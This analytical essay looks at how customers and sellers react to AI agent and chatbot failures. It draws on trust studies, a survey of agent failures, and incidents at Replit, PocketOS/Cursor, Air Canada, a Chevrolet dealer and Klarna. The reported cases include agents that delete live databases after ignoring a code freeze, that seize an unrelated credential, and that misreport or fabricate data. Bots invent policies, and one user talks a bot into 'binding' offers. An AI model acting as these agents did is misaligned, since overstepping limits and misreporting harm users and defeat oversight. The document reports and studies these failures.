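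*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found the same difference between AI and humans in one experiment but not in another. In the first experiment, which did not find it, 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In the version with misconduct, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment as an excuse for falling behind. People who read about a chatbot doing this thought worse of chatbot assistants in general, and people who read about a human doing it thought worse of human assistants to about the same extent.

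The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs or humans in general. One bad AI made participants think worse of all AIs, but a bad human had no such effect on their view of humans. The double standard thus appeared only when the comparison group was all humans, a group that participants belong to and know to be varied.

People in the second experiment judged the individual AI less harshly than a human who had done the same thing, even though they were harsher on AIs as a group. This is about the worst pattern for reputational feedback, because the seller at fault escapes much of the blame. But Manoli and colleagues measured moral opinions, not purchases, and only about a quarter of the people in their first experiment used AI or robotic devices at work.

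How much a failure counts against an AI system also depends on the task. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports lab experiments on the idea that people judge AI by what humans find difficult. They would then think much less of a system's overall ability after it failed at something easy for people, and much more of it after it succeeded at something hard. On that view, the deletion of Baude's files was a particularly damaging story because renumbering pages is easy for people. The story may also have been misleading, since tasks that are easy for people are not always easy for AI.

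### What people want from an agent that acts

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. The students knew chatbots well, but none had used an agent with such broad powers. Using fake documents and a test email account, they had OpenClaw find a payment deadline, compare internship offers, plan a schedule, check an assignment before submission, and write and send an email to a professor. After each task, they rated their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

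Participants trusted the agent least with the email, with average trust of 3.10 out of 5, against 3.80 or more for every other task. Their wish for the agent to ask first was also strongest for the email, at 4.65, while no other task scored above 2.85. Checking the assignment carried higher stakes, but a student could look at the answer before submitting anything, whereas a sent email could not be taken back. All 20 participants objected that the agent had sent the email without a preview, although sending it was part of the task and most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret".

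None of the students ruled out using the agent again. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. They most often asked for better previews, followed by stronger confirmation prompts and better security. They wanted to supervise the agent even though it had done a decent job, so some of the caution that surveys find after a publicised failure may have existed before it.

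For *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 users of agents that click and type on a person's behalf. One agent ordered two of an item without telling its user, and another accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. Users lost trust in the agents and gave them narrower tasks, watched them work, or ran them on isolated systems.

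But users also complained that constant confirmations slowed even simple jobs, and some felt they might as well do the work themselves. One estimated that agents took five to ten times as long as conventional methods. A worried buyer who finds an agent this slow has little reason to keep it.

### Mittal and colleagues' study of failures

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts written on eight Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find cases where an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not want, leaving out service outages and plain inability to do the job. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted these failures into 23 kinds. When they checked a sample by hand, they found that the model was nearly always right about the failures it reported but missed about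 a third, so the true number is higher.

Most of these failures would never make the news. The most common was continuing to run without making progress (15.4% of the total), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from the expected course or an agreed plan (11.5%). Bypassing a security control made up 1.3%.

Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of the total, while failures such as running on and wasting resources became a larger share. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions and users gave them bigger jobs. If so, these users responded to better behaviour by delegating more, roughly as Hendrycks predicts.

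In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent agent users, nearly half of them in software engineering. Each person read scenarios for five kinds of failure, which gave 365 sets of ratings. For each kind, they said whether they had experienced it themselves, then rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how willing they would be to delegate in future.

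People were least willing to delegate after an agent bypassed security controls. Their average willingness was 2.14, about 0.9 points lower than after the other failures. This is some evidence that buyers dislike the kind of behaviour behind the break-ins of 2026. But the category also includes skipping a verification step or deleting a file that locks others out, which are far milder than entering another company's computers.

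People expected the failures they thought most serious to be the hardest to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Only 5 of the 17 people who rated the bypassing of security controls had experienced it, as far as they knew. Users may therefore never react to the failures they would mind most unless they hear about them from someone else.

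Public complaints and unprompted recall are both poor guides to how common a failure is. How often a kind of failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many of its raters had experienced it (a correlation of 0.03). Thirteen of 16 raters had met an agent that flattered or apologised too much, yet nobody mentioned this when asked to recall a failure. Researchers had also given far more attention to leaks of private information, which 1 of 14 raters had experienced, than to agents that kept running without making progress, which 11 of 17 had.

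The most useful result for predicting demand is the difference between people who had lived through a failure and people who had only imagined it:

| Rater's experience of the failure | Ratings | Perceived severity | Willingness to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had experienced it | 187 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Had not, but thought it plausible | 114 | 0.60 higher | 0.87 lower |
| Had not, and thought it implausible | 64 | 0.84 higher | 0.98 lower |

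A gap of 0.87 is large on a scale of 1 to 5, and about as big as the gap between bypassing security controls and the other failures. Mittal and colleagues adjusted for the person and the kind of failure, so the gap does not arise simply because common failures tend to be mild. But two people can still have very different experiences of the same kind of failure. A user whose agent once skipped a test and a user whose agent switched off a firewall might both report a bypassed control.

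The survey also leaves out people who gave up on agents after a failure, because it recruited only current users. As a rough check, suppose the users who had experienced a failure gave an average willingness of 3.5, and those who had quit would have answered 1. The gap of 0.87 would then disappear if about 35% of everyone who had experienced a failure had quit. A quit rate that high seems implausible after flattery, but much less so after a deleted database. Another limitation is that the survey measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. An Anthropic analysis that Mittal and colleagues cite does measure behaviour. It found that the share of Claude Code interactions in which users delegated a task rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025, but it too leaves out anyone who had stopped using the product.

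### The remedies users chose

Mittal and colleagues also asked people what they did, or would do, about each failure. Those who had experienced an agent overstepping its authority, for example by doing extra work or taking a drastic step without asking, limited which tools it could use or what it could do without approval. Those who had experienced an agent misreporting its work or cheating on a test checked more of the results by hand.

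Better instructions were the most common long-term remedy overall, at 36%. This is a weak safeguard, since ignoring instructions was the second most common failure on Reddit. Withholding access is more reliable, because an agent that is able to delete a database might do so even when firmly told to leave it alone.

After an agent changed more than the task required, one participant discarded the changes and redid the fix by hand. The participant remained a customer but then gave the agent much less freedom, setting clearer limits on tasks, adding an automatic check, and reviewing every change before accepting it. Even so, the participant called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

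People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose narrower permissions, while those with experience tended to prefer instructions and manual checks. A frightening report may therefore lead new users to restrict an agent's access, and with practice they may replace the restriction with less strict measures. This is a guess, because the survey questioned each person only once and so could not show how individuals change.

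### Users who carry on after errors

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. The participants included daily chatbot users and some of their friends or relatives. The users kept video diaries and gave two-hour interviews at home or at work, where the researchers often went through their recent AI chats with them. Most said AI had made them more capable, and even serious errors barely changed how much these people used it.

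Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot. She also credited AI with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, which mattered much more to her than the failed presentation.

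Sal, a medical student, got investment advice that contained an invented figure, and noticed only after a long conversation. He already expected errors, so this one did not make him more cautious. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said.

Beacock and colleagues conclude that theories in which people trust a machine when it performs well and stop trusting it when it fails don't explain this behaviour. Their participants weighed the benefits of AI against the harm from its errors. Teddy, a salesman, said that a small chance of a wrong answer was worth taking if the consequences were fairly minor. This is close to the buyer's calculation of expected loss, except that the benefits included feeling more capable, which Beacock and colleagues warn may be partly an illusion.

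When ChatGPT got stuck on a task, Teddy punished the failure by switching to a rival chatbot, DeepSeek, which solved the task at once. DeepSeek gained some of his business, but his total use of AI did not fall. Customers like him give sellers a reason to fix failures that, unlike a deleted database, are easy to see and escape.

The study almost certainly understates how many people stop using chatbots after errors, because it recruited only people who still used them every day. It is also about chatbots, which mostly leave the action to the user. The error took up Rhonda's evening, but an agent with access to her files could have lost her business plan. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that people who get a lot out of AI tolerate errors they can repair.

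### Reading about a risk and living with it

In the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing a model make errors made people less willing to use it. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a failure were the most willing to delegate again. These findings can both be right, because the experiments compared people who had seen errors with people who had seen none, whereas everyone in the survey had just read about a failure. The results suggest that people trust an AI system most before they think about its failures, less once they have experienced some, and least when they have only read about them. However, neither study compared all three groups directly, and a model that ranks students is very different from a coding agent.

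People also differ in how much they lose by quitting. The model in the experiment saved nobody any work, so it was easy to give up. Someone who stops using a coding agent may lose hours every week, so an error that would make others quit can merely annoy them.

Mittal and colleagues link their result to the description-experience gap, a finding from research on risky choices that people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk when they know it from experience. One reason is that people often don't experience a rare event themselves. Suppose an agent causes a serious loss once in every 1,000 unsupervised tasks, the rate that made supervision worthwhile in the earlier example. After 200 tasks each, 82% of its users will have had no loss. Judging by their own experience, they have no reason to pay for supervision, and they are likely to underestimate the risk. Somebody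 who has read about one loss but never used the agent knows of one failure and no successes, and so is likely to overestimate the risk.

This explains only part of the survey result, because respondents with experience had encountered the failure themselves, yet were less deterred. They may have learned that they could repair the damage, or their own case may have been mild. Either way, their experience would be a poor guide to an irreversible failure, such as losing a live database with no backup.

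If the gap applies to purchases, bad publicity should deter more new customers than existing ones. That could still hurt sellers if most of their expected profit comes from future customers. Bad publicity could also lead new customers to restrict their agents' permissions at first.

Worried newcomers' restraint may not last, because their successes accumulate as they use an agent. At 20 tasks a day, a user gets through 1,000 in ten working weeks. If the agent causes an average of one serious loss per 1,000 tasks, 37% of users will have had none by then. Many of them will probably have loosened the permissions they chose after reading the news, unless a company rule or default setting prevents it.

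## Coding agents that deleted live databases

Surveys rarely track what a customer buys after a serious failure. Coding agents deleted the live databases of two founders, whose later choices can be traced because they wrote about the failure on X and kept writing afterwards. Both recovered their data within days and continued to use AI agents.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. In July 2025 he was using the coding service Replit to try "vibe coding", which means describing an app in ordinary language and letting an AI agent write it. After he had spent more than 100 hours on this, the agent deleted his live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about as many companies, according to SaaStr. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital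 letters.

The freeze was only an instruction, and Replit had no way to enforce it. The agent could reach the live data because Replit's apps used one database for both testing and real customers, which Lemkin had not realised.

The agent then gave false accounts of what had happened. It wrote that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, would not work, but Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data anyway. He also said the agent had made up data to hide bugs, according to Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says*. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs put the number of invented user accounts at about 4,000.

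The Stack, a technology news site, had little sympathy for the user. It pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback function, and it questioned whether "production" was the right word for what looked like a pet project. If that is right, the deletion gave the user only a few bad days, even though it made news around the world.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly two days after Lemkin's post. He called the deletion "unacceptable", offered a refund, and said staff had worked through the weekend to separate test databases from live ones. The company also improved its rollback system, gave the agent access to Replit's documentation so it would describe recovery options correctly, and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. SaaStr noted that none of this would truly enforce a code freeze.

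Lemkin replied to Masad, "Mega improvements - love it!", in a post that SFist reproduced. Two days later, he wrote that he was not loyal to Replit or even a fan, but that the app still had advantages, the first being that he knew it. He had tried a competitor's app the day before, but the effort of learning another tool kept him with Replit.

According to Leo's Lightbulbs, Lemkin had vowed never to trust Replit's agent again. He may well have kept that vow while using it every day. He wrote that AI agents "cannot be trusted, and that is by design", and advised people to know exactly what data an agent can touch. He told Fortune that if the same thing happened again, he would challenge the agent's claim that the data was gone. SaaStr recommended using such tools for prototypes and less important apps, and traditional methods for anything a business depends on. This kind of caution would barely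 show up in sales figures.

### Replit's revenue

Replit was growing fast before the deletion. Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, reports in *Replit at $106M ARR* that Replit's paying customers rose from 15,000 to 175,000 in about a year. Replit (2025) announced a revenue figure that September, and Asplund (2026), in *Replit passes $500M/year*, gives Sacra's later estimates. The table shows annualised revenue, which is roughly a recent month's revenue times twelve. The growth rates are approximate and treat "June" and "April" as the middle of the month.

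| Date | Annualised revenue | Source | Monthly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $16m | Sacra | |
| June 2025 | $106m | Sacra | 41% |
| 10 September 2025 | $150m | Replit | 13% |
| End of 2025 | $300m | Asplund | 21% |
| April 2026 | $525m | Asplund | 17% |

Replit's revenue grew most slowly in the period that includes the deletion and then grew faster, which is consistent with a short-lived loss of customers. If revenue had grown by 21% a month from June, as it did in the autumn, it would have reached about $180 million by September, $30 million more than Replit announced.

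However, the deletion may have caused none of that shortfall. The slow period began over a month before it. The June number is also an outside estimate, while the September number is the company's own. *Replit hits $3B valuation on $150 million annualized revenue* (Bort, 2025) reports that Masad had given only $100 million for June, which would raise growth in the slow period to 15%. Replit also launched a new agent on the day it announced the $150 million, which could explain the faster autumn. The figures rule out a lasting collapse in sales, but they are consistent with either a dip that lasted a few months or no dip at all.

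Investors also remained willing to back Replit, valuing it at $3 billion in September 2025 and $9 billion the following March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026). Data Phoenix reported at the time of the second deal that Replit had more than 50 million users, up from the 40 million it had claimed in September, and was on track for $1 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The user count is weak evidence of demand, since only about one in 230 of the earlier 40 million was paying.

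### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using a coding agent in staging, a test version of the system. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Another company, Railway, hosted PocketOS's data.

According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent found that a login credential didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. To do that, it needed a key to Railway's API, which programs use to send Railway commands, so it searched for one and found it in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

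The agent then sent a single command, guessing that it would affect only the test system. But that volume held both the live database and Railway's routine backups of it, and the command erased them all in nine seconds. If someone had deleted the volume through Railway's website, Railway would have waited 48 hours before erasing it, and Crane could have cancelled the deletion. Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the older API route the agent used had no such delay.

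Farrant reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

He had alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. His post about the incident then spread, eventually getting more than 6.8 million views. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got in touch and the data was back within 30 minutes. Railway restored it from separate off-site backups that it keeps for disasters.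 A customer whose post drew less attention might have waited much longer.

Reports can continue to list a harm after it has been reversed. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" among the consequences. The entry is dated 27 April, about when Crane learned that he had the data back.

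### Three firms to blame

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, but he called Railway's failures "arguably worse" because they affected every customer with live data there. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* also reported that most of his criticism was of Railway. He put off discussing Anthropic's share of the responsibility until a later post, but stressed that he had paid for a top model, to preempt the argument that a better one would have prevented the deletion.

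Others assigned blame differently. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a key with full permissions. Abdelwahab admitted that Railway's process made it easy to create a key with too much access. The Daily WTF, a site about bad software, put more of the blame on Crane's team for leaving such a powerful key where an agent could find it. Leib's article mistakenly called Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", but the two are separate companies.

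Within days, Railway introduced a 48-hour delay that now applies to deletions through the API and to the deletion of backups. Crane had asked for a stricter safeguard, a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. The delay protects only customers who notice the deletion in time. A company whose agent deleted a little-used database on a Friday afternoon might not notice until Monday morning, after the 48 hours had passed.

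Crane had also asked for keys limited to particular operations and for published recovery times. Railway promised to make it clearer how much access each key gives, but its blog post set no deadline for recovering data. Cooper said that all the platform improvements so far had been in development before the deletion, so bad publicity may have sped up these improvements rather than prompted them.

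Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, published after the recovery, noted that neither Cursor, which makes the agent, nor Anthropic, which makes the model, had made a similar announcement. Railway, which hosted the data, made the visible repairs. This makes sense if Railway could make the easiest fix, and its customers are safer for it. But a delay at Railway does not protect a customer whose agent makes the same guess on another company's servers.

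Crane's views softened quickly. His post had advised readers to reconsider their hosting provider and said he had contacted lawyers. Once he had his data back, he wrote that he had always loved Railway's tools and wanted to help improve them. He told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day for everything his company did. "I think you'd be stupid not to," he said. He did not say whether he would keep using Cursor.

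| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | International coverage of Lemkin's posts | Over 6.8 million views of one post, and international coverage |
| Blame | Mainly Replit, though some blamed Lemkin | Mainly Railway, then Cursor; some blamed Crane |
| Customer's later behaviour | Kept using Replit, with more suspicion | Kept using AI daily and made peace with Railway |
| Seller's change | Separate databases, better rollback, a planning mode | Delayed deletion at Railway; nothing announced by Cursor or Anthropic that week |
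| Later demand | Annualised revenue about five times higher after ten months | About $2.6bn a year from Cursor's business customers in June |

The last figure in the table comes from company data that Cursor shared with Reuters (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). That month SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. It had secured the option to do so in April, so the price is not evidence of the deletion's effect. But SpaceX could have paid $10 billion for a partnership instead, and it had every opportunity to investigate, so it evidently did not consider the deleted database a reason to abandon the purchase.

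Cursor was losing market share to competitors anyway. Digital Applied (2026), citing data from the payments company Ramp, puts its share at 26% in May 2026, down 15 percentage points from June 2025. Ten of those eleven months came before the PocketOS deletion, so the deletion cannot explain most of the fall. Earlier incidents might have contributed. Crane's post mentions several, including one in December 2025 in which Cursor's agent acknowledged an order to run nothing and then ran more commands. Those incidents had not stopped Crane from using Cursor, either because he had not heard of them before his own loss or because he thought his safety rules would protect him.

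### The customers nobody hears about

Neither founder left for good. Customers who did would be harder to find, because they have little reason to announce that they cancelled. Companies that decided not to buy Cursor after reading about PocketOS would be hard to find for the same reason. The rental firms that lost their bookings had not chosen the agent, and their natural response would be to leave PocketOS. That would hurt Crane's business, but it would affect Cursor only if he then switched tools.

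Revenue totals are too coarse to reveal such losses. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 views of Crane's post put off a customer who would have paid Cursor $1,000 a year. Cursor would lose 6,800 customers and $6.8 million a year. That would be a strong reaction to one post, but the loss would be about 0.26% of what businesses were paying the company, and growth would hide it.

Lemkin and Crane are also unusual victims, because each had a large audience, got a personal response from a chief executive, and recovered the data. A founder who permanently lost three months of bookings and heard nothing from the seller might have a very different opinion of AI agents. Still, the two cases show that a customer may stay even after a serious failure and an angry public post.

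Other sellers of coding agents also kept growing despite the deletions. Cognition makes Devin, an agent that takes on software tasks with little supervision. Cognition (2026) announced in September that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, less than two years after Devin became generally available. Its customers include GE Aerospace and the carmaker Rivian, large companies that can be selective about suppliers. Nobody knows how much faster Devin would have sold if no agent had deleted a database.

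### Fixes that allow more autonomy

Replit's main fix was to block its agent from touching live data by default. At first, developers had to move changes into the live database by hand, but Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that Replit planned to let the agent help with this later.

The agent still had a lot of freedom inside the test area. Adversa AI's *Replit Agent Security Risks* describes full access to files, commands and the development database, with nobody approving each command. Adversa sells AI security services and so has an interest in finding risks, but this arrangement is what one would expect, because there is much less reason to interrupt the agent once a mistake can no longer destroy customers' data.

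Less than eight weeks after its agent deleted Lemkin's database, Replit launched Agent 3 and advertised it as ten times more autonomous than earlier versions. The first version could work alone for 2 minutes, the second for 20, and the third for 200. Replit's *Agent 3 Launch* (2025) mentions that users could monitor the agent live, but the main selling point was that they didn't need to. This suggests Replit wasn't worried about being known for unsupervised agents. It had apparently concluded that customers objected to losing their data, not to the agent working alone.

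Railway's delay restricts the agent even less, because the agent can send the same command as before and a person can undo it. Abdelwahab also described new tools for agents, with keys that expire quickly and a choice of which projects each agent can reach. Railway's own agent must submit destructive changes to a user for review. These controls are tighter, but Railway presents them as a way to serve more customers who let an agent do most of the work.

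Prisma, a database software supplier further down the chain, also moved to supervised use, though it was not at the centre of either scandal. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions agents that dropped 87 tables after a warning and deleted a database along with its backups. Prisma had already made its software refuse the most destructive commands from any agent it detected until a person consented.

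But Prisma considers asking for consent a stopgap. Its newer design is meant to make the catastrophic action impossible to start. Madden calls the deletions failures of tools, not of agents, and argues that people should be able to give an agent a database and expect it to be safe. On this view, the way to respond to a mishap is to build environments where agents need less supervision.

All three companies limited what an agent can destroy or how long the damage lasts, and Replit then let its agent work alone for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted the new limits, since they expect companies to keep restricting access and making actions reversible. Replit's longer run time is closer to Hendrycks's view, because a seller has less reason to keep its other limits once mishaps are rarer or less damaging. Customers may be better off with both changes, since an agent that runs for 200 minutes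 without access to live data is probably safer for a company like SaaStr than one that runs for 20 minutes with it.

But the protection covers only the kind of harm that designers have thought of. A separate database does not stop an agent from sending a client a foolish email, which a backup cannot undo. This matters more as tasks get broader. In November 2026, sixteen months after the deletion, Replit (2026) introduced Missions, in which a customer sets a goal and a swarm of agents works towards it within a budget and other limits. One of its examples is "win our first 10 paying enterprise customers". The agents work out which industries to target and which buyers to approach. This goal has an end point, unlike Hendrycks's "find new ways to make money", but it is much closer to that than to the task of building Lemkin's app.

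## Customer-service bots that made unauthorised promises

Lemkin and Crane chose the agents that deleted their databases, so they could also decide whether to keep paying for the product. The buyer of a customer-service bot is the firm that deploys it, but the person who gets a false promise is the firm's customer, who did not choose the bot and usually doesn't know who built it.

When a bot makes an unauthorised promise, the customer can leave the firm or insist on talking to a human, and the firm can restrict the bot, replace it or switch it off. The bot's developer loses money only if the customer's annoyance leads the firm to spend less. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that reckless AI agents can harm developers' reputations, but such harm is unlikely when the public doesn't know the developer's name.

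Most service bots have far less freedom than a coding agent, since they answer one customer at a time and may only be able to reply. But nobody approves the reply before the customer reads it, and it can commit the firm to something the firm never meant to offer.

### Air Canada's refund

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. It replied that someone who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought a full-price flight from Vancouver to Toronto that day and a return flight five days later, which together cost about C$1,640.

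Air Canada refused to refund the difference. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. The airline also offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, ruled on the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another.

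Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The individual amounts in the decision actually add up to C$670.88 in damages, because two of its totals are wrong by $10.)

The ruling is well known but narrow. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and Rivers found Air Canada liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A firm that had tested its bot thoroughly might have won. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers did not have to decide whether such terms could protect an airline. Another firm could therefore respond by rewriting its terms and leaving its bot unchanged.

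A reporter could not find the chatbot on Air Canada's website in the week of the ruling, but the airline did not confirm that it had withdrawn the bot. If it had, the ruling and the press coverage are more likely reasons than a loss of passengers, because someone flying from Vancouver to Toronto probably cares more about the price and the departure time than about the chatbot.

The Air Canada case has become a standard example of generative AI inventing facts. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the head of a security company who used it that way. But Moffatt's chat took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of system it was using. The bot may have been following an old, badly written script. If so, this is spillover, in which people partly blamed newer AI products for the failure of an older technology.

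### The one-dollar car and other pranks

In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with everything he said and to call each offer legally binding. He then asked for a new Tahoe, an expensive SUV, for one dollar. The bot agreed, and millions of people saw his screenshots. The dealer took the bot off its website and did not sell him the car. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the customer won partly because it was reasonable to believe the chatbot. Bakke could hardly have argued the same about an offer he had dictated himself.

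Similar stories spread because they are funny. Fisher (2025) recalls in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* that a frustrated customer got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how terrible the company was. DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot. In January 2025, Virgin Money's bot told a customer off for using the word "Virgin".

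The dealer and DPD acted more drastically than many firms whose bots have done real harm, probably because they had little to lose by it. A car dealer sells cars in person and can manage without a chatbot. A firm whose bot does the work of several hundred people would find it much harder to switch the bot off over a joke.

### Cursor's invented login rule

In April 2025, the coding tool Cursor logged some users out when they switched between computers. One of them asked customer support why and got an email signed "Sam". The email, quoted by eWeek, said Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor had no such rule, and Sam was an AI bot. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, citing The Register, attributes the logouts to a bug that appeared on slow connections.

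The user posted the answer on Reddit, and others replied that they were cancelling their subscriptions. One of them used ten machines at once and did not want to pay for ten subscriptions. Fisher reports that Cursor took three hours to correct the answer, and by then the story was going viral.

These customers cancelled because of the rule, not because Cursor used AI. They thought Cursor had decided to charge them several times over, and most probably had little reason to leave once they learned it hadn't. People may forgive brands more readily when an algorithm is at fault, as Longoni and colleagues note, but Cursor's customers at first believed they were reading a company policy.

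Cursor also faced complaints that it had let a bot pass as a person, which correcting the rule did not address. Michael Truell, one of its founders, apologised, said that the company had refunded the user, and announced that it now labelled AI replies to support emails. Cursor still used AI as the first filter for those emails. A label may prompt customers to check a reply, but it does not make the bot less likely to invent another rule. It also leaves the checking to customers, which Rivers had said Air Canada's passengers should not have to do.

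Neither Goldman nor Fisher could say how many customers Cursor lost. Goldman put Cursor's annual revenue at $100 million when the story broke. Seven weeks later, SiliconANGLE's *Anysphere raises $900M for its AI-powered Cursor code editor* (2025) gave reported annualised revenue of $500 million and a valuation of $9.9 billion for Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. Cursor had probably passed $100 million some months before April, so much of that growth may have come before the bot's mistake. Even so, a substantial loss of customers would be hard to reconcile with these figures. If 10,000 people had cancelled the standard plan, which cost $20 a month at the time, Cursor would have lost $2.4 million a year, or about half a percent of its annualised revenue in June.

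The incident did not stop Cursor from using AI for support either. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the company had built an internal AI help desk that handled 80% of its employees' support tickets. Wrong answers are less risky there because employees have no subscription to cancel and less reason to complain publicly.

SpaceX went ahead with its purchase of Cursor and completed it on 14 August 2026, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026). It wanted Cursor because its own AI model, Grok, had fallen behind rivals at writing code, according to *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026). SpaceX still had that reason to buy Cursor after the support desk sent one false email.

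Goldman's article includes one customer who did leave because of poor AI service, though her story would never have gone viral. Melanie Warrick, who co-founded a healthcare AI start-up, kept getting the same error from Cursor's agent. She wrote to support several times and received the same canned reply, which she thought AI had probably written. "I stopped using it," she said, because the agent didn't work and trying to get it fixed took too much effort.

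### Klarna's return to human staff

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, is the best-known case of a firm that changed course without a famous failure. In 2024, its chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, helped with two thirds of customer-service requests and did work equivalent to that of 700 full-time staff. Klarna expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*.

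In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, which resulted in "lower quality". He said Klarna would invest in human support and that customers would always be able to reach a person. EMARKETER called this a sharp reversal, and many other outlets treated it as proof that replacing staff with AI had failed.

The hiring plan itself was less dramatic, since the new workers would mostly replace other people and the bot would carry on as before. Klarna was testing a scheme in which people log in from home and answer customers when they like, much as Uber drivers choose when to drive. Siemiatkowski hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna was paying other companies to provide, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

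Within two weeks, Siemiatkowski denied that he had retreated. In an interview summarised in OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, he said that the headlines were wrong and that Klarna was giving AI more customer-service work. March's (2025) *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* reports that the bot was doing the work of 800 full-time staff, up from 700.

Siemiatkowski said that satisfaction depends on the question. AI often handled basic tasks, such as checking whether a payment had gone through, more efficiently than people did, he said, but customers with complex problems tended to be happier with a skilled person. March adds a reason to be careful with Klarna's early success. Siemiatkowski admitted that the company's phone menus and help pages had not been very good before it introduced the bot, so the bot may have answered many easy questions that customers of a better-organised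 firm would never have needed to ask.

By early 2026, this division of labour was Klarna's official strategy. Siemiatkowski told a podcast that AI would be "the cheap customer service" that everyone gets, and compared human help to handmade furniture, which people came to value more after factories began making cheap furniture. According to CX Dive, Klarna was recruiting its own customers as service agents, and he said satisfaction with them was "through the roof". He still expected the company to shrink from about 3,000 employees to under 2,000 by 2030. CX Foundation (2026) reports his claim that nobody at Klarna had lost a job to the bot, because the company had cut outsourcing and not replaced people who left.

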